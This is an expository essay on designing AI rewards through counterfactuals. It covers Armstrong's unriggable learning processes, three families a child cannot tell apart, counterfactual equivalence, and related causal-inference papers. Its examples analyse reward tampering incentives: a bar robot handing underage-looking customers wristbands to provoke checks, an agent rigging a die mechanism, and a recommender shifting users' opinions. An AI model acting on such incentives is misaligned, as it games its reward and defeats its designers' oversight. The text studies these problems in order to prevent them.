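### Three families that a child can't tell apart

Armstrong gives three small environments that show the problem. In each, the agent acts once, choosing between two actions that each have two equally likely outcomes. We can picture them as three versions of the family in which a child asks about its career, provided that the child can ask only one parent. Both parents say "banker" half the time:

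- In the **improvising family**, neither parent has an answer until the child asks.
- In the **half-prepared family**, the mother has made up her mind in advance, but the father improvises.
- In the **agreed family**, the parents have chosen a shared answer in advance.

The model of the improvising family has a single initial state. The other two models each have two, "banker" and "doctor", which look the same to the child.

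Let the default policy be "ask the mother", and let X be the event that the child hears "banker". The table shows the values of I_Y given by the default-policy formula. The last column applies them to the small grid with the money and the stethoscope.

| Family | I_Y after asking the mother | I_Y after asking the father | Best plan in the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvising | 1/2 | 1/2 | Take the money without asking (4.9) |
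| Half-prepared | 0 or 1 | 1/2 | Ask the mother (5.0) |
| Agreed | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | Ask the father, who is nearer (5.2) |

The value for the improvising family is strange because the child can follow the default policy exactly, hear its mother say "banker", and still have a reward that gives banking a weight of only one half. This happens because the formula averages over everything the mother might say from the initial state, and her actual answer gives no information about that state.

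Armstrong calls two environments equivalent if, for every policy, they give the same probability to every continuation of every history. All three families are equivalent, so the child could not tell from anything it might hear which family it belongs to, even though it should behave differently in each.

Counterfactual equivalence is a stricter condition. Imagine a list that fixes how every chance event would turn out, whatever anybody did. Several agents share an environment if they share one list, so that two agents who take the same action in the same state on the same turn get the same result. Two environments are counterfactually equivalent if, for any group of agents with policies π1, π2 and so on, and any histories h1, h2 and so on, they give the same value to:

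sum over lists L of P(L) × P(h1 | L, π1) × P(h2 | L, π2) × …

Suppose one sibling asks the mother and the other asks the father. The probability that the first hears "banker" and the second hears "doctor" is 1/4 in the improvising and half-prepared families, but zero in the agreed family. The improvising and half-prepared families are counterfactually equivalent to each other but not to the agreed family.

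### Moving all chance into the initial state

The default-policy formula gives different values for the improvising and half-prepared families, even though a whole group of siblings couldn't tell them apart. Armstrong's remedy is to make the list part of the initial state, so that the only uncertainty is which list the world starts with, and everything after that is deterministic. By Theorem 7 of the 2018 paper, the new environment is counterfactually equivalent to the original for as many turns as the list covers. To build it, we write out every possible list and multiply the probabilities of each list's entries to get the probability of that list.

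For the improvising family, four lists have a probability above zero: BB, BD, DB and DD, with the mother's answer first. Each has a probability of 1/4. If the mother says "banker", only BB and BD remain, and I_Y is 1. If the father says "banker", only BB and DB remain, and I_Y is 1/2. These values are the same as for the half-prepared family, so the discrepancy is gone.

Designers can use any deterministic model that is counterfactually equivalent to their original one. Theorem 9 shows that if one of these models can express a given "pure learning process", all of them can. Such a process assigns a fixed number between 0 and 1 to each initial state and averages these numbers, weighting each by the state's probability given the history. I_Y has this form, so the theorem applies to it.

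The proof groups together initial states that lead to the same history under every deterministic policy. Each group has the same probability in every model. States in the same group give the same result under the default policy, so I_Y has the same value in every model.

The general construction produces a very large number of states. The model of the improvising family has 5 states, one for the start and four for the outcomes. With two actions, that makes 10 combinations of state and action. Each list names one of 5 initial states, and one of 5 next states for each combination, which gives 5 × 5¹⁰ lists. Each expanded state records a list, the current state and one of two turns, for a total of 5¹² × 2, or 488,281,250 states. Armstrong points out that 8 states are enough, four for the initial states and four for the outcomes. The general construction also grows with the number of turns, so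 designers of a realistic agent would have to find a similar shortcut.

The remedy also leaves designers to decide which model to expand. Expanding the model of the improvising family gives four lists and independent answers, while expanding the model of the agreed family gives only BB and DD. In the grid, if the designers assume that the parents agree but their answers are actually independent, the child asks its father and earns an average of 2.45 by its mother's standard, instead of the 5.0 it could have earned. If they assume independence but the parents agree, the child makes the longer trip to its mother and loses only 0.2.

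Asking the mother is safe in both cases because it means following the default policy, so the actual outcome is the same as the counterfactual one. But an agent that always had to follow the default policy to find out its reward would lose much of the benefit of the method.

The wristband robot faces a similar problem if its default policy is never to give a band. Suppose the robot follows this policy and a human then gives the customer a band. If the initial state contains only the customer's age, I_Y is 1/100, the chance that a human checks. Serving a drink is then worth −0.98, so the robot refuses. If the initial state also records whether a human will check, I_Y is 1 and the robot serves the drink.

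If the default is "always check ID", both models give the same result, because the band then depends only on age. Designers can therefore avoid much of the difficulty by choosing a default policy under which X follows from stable facts.

### How far assumptions can narrow the answer

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, show how two models with identical probabilities can give contradictory answers, each with complete certainty. Suppose two actions have these probabilities for four outcomes:

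| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action taken | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Alternative action | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

One way to produce a random outcome is to divide the line from 0 to 1 into intervals, one per outcome, and pick a random point. Suppose the agent's action led to outcome 2. If the intervals are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the point lies between 0.25 and 0.5, and the alternative action would have led to outcome 3. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, the point lies in the same range, but the alternative action would have led to outcome 4. Both orders reproduce every probability in the table, so no data can show which is right.

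Oberst and Sontag regard outcome 3 as implausible, since the alternative action makes it less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before. They rule it out with a condition called counterfactual stability, which lets the outcome change only to one whose probability is multiplied by a larger factor than the observed outcome's. They also give a model that satisfies the condition, which adds a random number to the logarithm of each outcome's probability and picks the outcome with the highest total. The random numbers stay the same when the action changes. This model gives definite probabilities for what would have happened, but data can't distinguish it from rival models.

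Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, calculate the range of answers from every causal model that fits, instead of choosing a single model. In one of their examples, an alternative has two possible outcomes, with ordinary probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. Given what actually happened, the counterfactual probability of each could be anything from 0 to 1. They narrow the range by assuming counterfactual stability and a second condition, under which the hypothetical case can't raise the probability of an outcome that was possible but didn't happen. The two probabilities then can't exceed 0.4 and 0.6, and since they must add up to 1, they equal those values. Where a range remains, the method chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward.

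These assumptions don't help with Armstrong's families. In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026), Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti extend the method to models with probabilities estimated from limited data. They point out that the assumptions place no restriction on two actions that have no possible outcomes in common. In Armstrong's environments, "the mother says banker" and "the father says banker" are different outcomes, so after the father has answered, the probability that the mother would have said "banker" can be anything from 0 to 1.

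If the designers instead recorded only the word the child hears, the two actions would have the same outcomes with the same probabilities. Counterfactual stability would then imply that the parents always agree. Relabelling the outcomes shouldn't change what the mother would have said, so designers need an independent reason to assume counterfactual stability, such as knowing that the parents have talked.

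### What causal diagrams take for granted

Another way to study these rewards is with causal influence diagrams, in which nodes stand for the agent's decisions, its reward and other variables, and arrows show which variables directly affect which. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to prove that an agent can have an incentive to control a variable as a means to reward only if a path of arrows leads from its decision, through that variable, to its reward.

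In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues represent the policy counterfactual by drawing most of the world twice. The agent acts as it chooses in one copy and follows the default policy in the other. Its reward depends on what happens in the first copy, but the reward function comes from the second. No arrow leads from the agent's real actions to the second copy, so the agent cannot influence that reward function.

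Real events can be evidence about hypothetical ones because the two copies share background causes. But the diagram's arrows don't determine how strong this evidence is. The same diagram could describe parents who always agree or parents whose answers are unrelated. The agent has no incentive to tamper in either case, but the reward it ends up pursuing depends on which description is right.

The designers also have to know which arrows to leave out of the causal diagram. The result on tampering assumes that the reward function carries no information about how the world will respond to the agent. If a user's corrections also revealed where the diamonds were, for example, the agent could have a reason to provoke corrections.

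*Agent Incentives* gives the more familiar example of a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The system may have an incentive to change users' opinions so that they click more. The designers could instead reward it for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original opinions. This works only if the model describes the user as they were before the system influenced them. If its training data come from people who have already read a long series of recommended posts, its predictions will include the influence the designers wanted to exclude. The paper suggests training the model on posts offered individually. *Counterfactual control incentives*, a post that criticizes this kind of analysis, stresses that the result depends on what stays unchanged when we replace one variable with its hypothetical version.

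### Rare events in the model and in the world

The causal counterfactual avoids the problem of the three families because it refers only to events that either happen or don't. With Taylor's die, engineers can count how often the mechanism presses or blocks the button. Small errors in these frequencies do little harm. Once the button is down, the probability of Y1 only multiplies R1 by a constant, so a wrong value doesn't change which policy is best. Before the button is down, an agent that thinks presses are twice as common as blocks will give R1 twice the weight in its preparations.

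The agent must be unable to influence the rare events in the real world as well as in the model. For the wristband robot, Armstrong and O'Rourke prove this by adding a hidden variable to the initial state, which determines whether a human will check the customer and has a 1 in 100 chance of being "yes". Y1 then means that, in the initial state, the customer is of age and the variable is "yes". The robot can't change the initial state, so Y1 is unriggable.

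The proof is correct for that model, but real staff may choose whom to check after seeing what the robot has done. Suppose they check 3 in 100 of the customers who look underage but have just received a band, and 1 in 100 of everybody else. For a customer who looks underage, giving a band now raises the probability of Y1 from 1/300 to 3/300. With the original rewards, the robot still withholds the band, because giving it has an expected total of −3/300 and withholding it has an expected total of 0. But if the designers triple the drinks reward, the totals become:

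- Give band: 9/300 − 6/300 = 3/300
- Withhold band: 3/300 − 1/300 = 2/300

The robot now gives bands to people who look underage in order to attract checks. With random checks, tripling the reward would change nothing.

A flaw in the die would be more serious. With the earlier rewards of 100 and 1, the agent expects 0.101 from a sound mechanism. If it can make the mechanism hold the button up every time, it expects 100, almost a thousand times as much. Rewarding the agent only in rare events therefore gives it a very strong reason to look for ways to cause them. A policy counterfactual has no such physical mechanism to attack.

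### When the agent's model is wrong

If the agent's model differs from the true one, Armstrong and O'Rourke advise designers to define these rewards using the agent's model. For example, suppose the wristband robot's default policy is "always check ID". The designers calculate I_Y assuming that judging by looks is correct two times out of three, but the robot has learned that it is correct nine times out of ten.

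For a customer who looks underage, the robot expects I_Y to average 1/10 if it asks for ID. If it doesn't ask, the designers' calculation leaves I_Y at about 1/3. The event is unriggable in the designers' model, but the robot can raise the expected value of I_Y by not asking. If the designers calculate I_Y from the robot's own beliefs instead, the expected value is 1/10 either way.

This removes the incentive to avoid the question, but mistakes in the robot's model now become mistakes in its reward. A medical simulation by Oberst and Sontag shows how certain such mistakes can look. They recorded the treatment of 1,000 simulated patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and hid the patients' glucose levels and diabetes status. They then learned a model from the remaining data and used it to find a new treatment policy.

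The new policy scored higher than the original treatment under three evaluation methods, including a counterfactual one, but it did worse when Oberst and Sontag tried it on new simulated patients. About 10% of the recorded patients had died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under the new policy. In one such case, the policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The model did not include glucose, and it had learned to predict that patients whose other vital signs were normal would usually go home once treatment stopped.

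An agent could be just as wrong about what people would have decided under a default policy if its model left out something that affects their decisions. Its designers would have no simulator to check its answer against.

Evidence from the actual history can correct some of these errors. *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (Buesing, Weber and colleagues, 2018) separates a model into background facts that the agent can't influence and rules for what follows from those facts and the agent's actions. The method infers the background facts from recorded experience instead of inventing new situations, then estimates how another policy would have done in the same situation. It evaluated policies better than ordinary simulation did in a version of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban where the agent sees very little of the board at any time.

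The puzzle suits the method because its rules are simple and deterministic, and the main uncertainty is about the starting layout. In the policy counterfactual, a long history can likewise improve the agent's beliefs about the initial state, P(s | h). But it improves the agent's estimate of q(s), the probability of X under the default policy, much less if the agent has never seen how people respond to that policy.

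More capable agents will probably have better models. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of long-term goals must have learned a model of how its environment works, and that researchers can recover this model from the agent's policy. Its proof covers deterministic agents that see the whole state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to agents that see only part of the state or act partly at random, though researchers can recover only a less accurate model from an agent that randomizes.

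Designers could use a recovered model to look for mistakes like the missing glucose readings and to calculate I_Y from the agent's own probabilities. But even a perfect model of what follows each action would be the same for the improvising family and the agreed family. Designers would still have to decide whether the father's answer is evidence of what the mother would have said.
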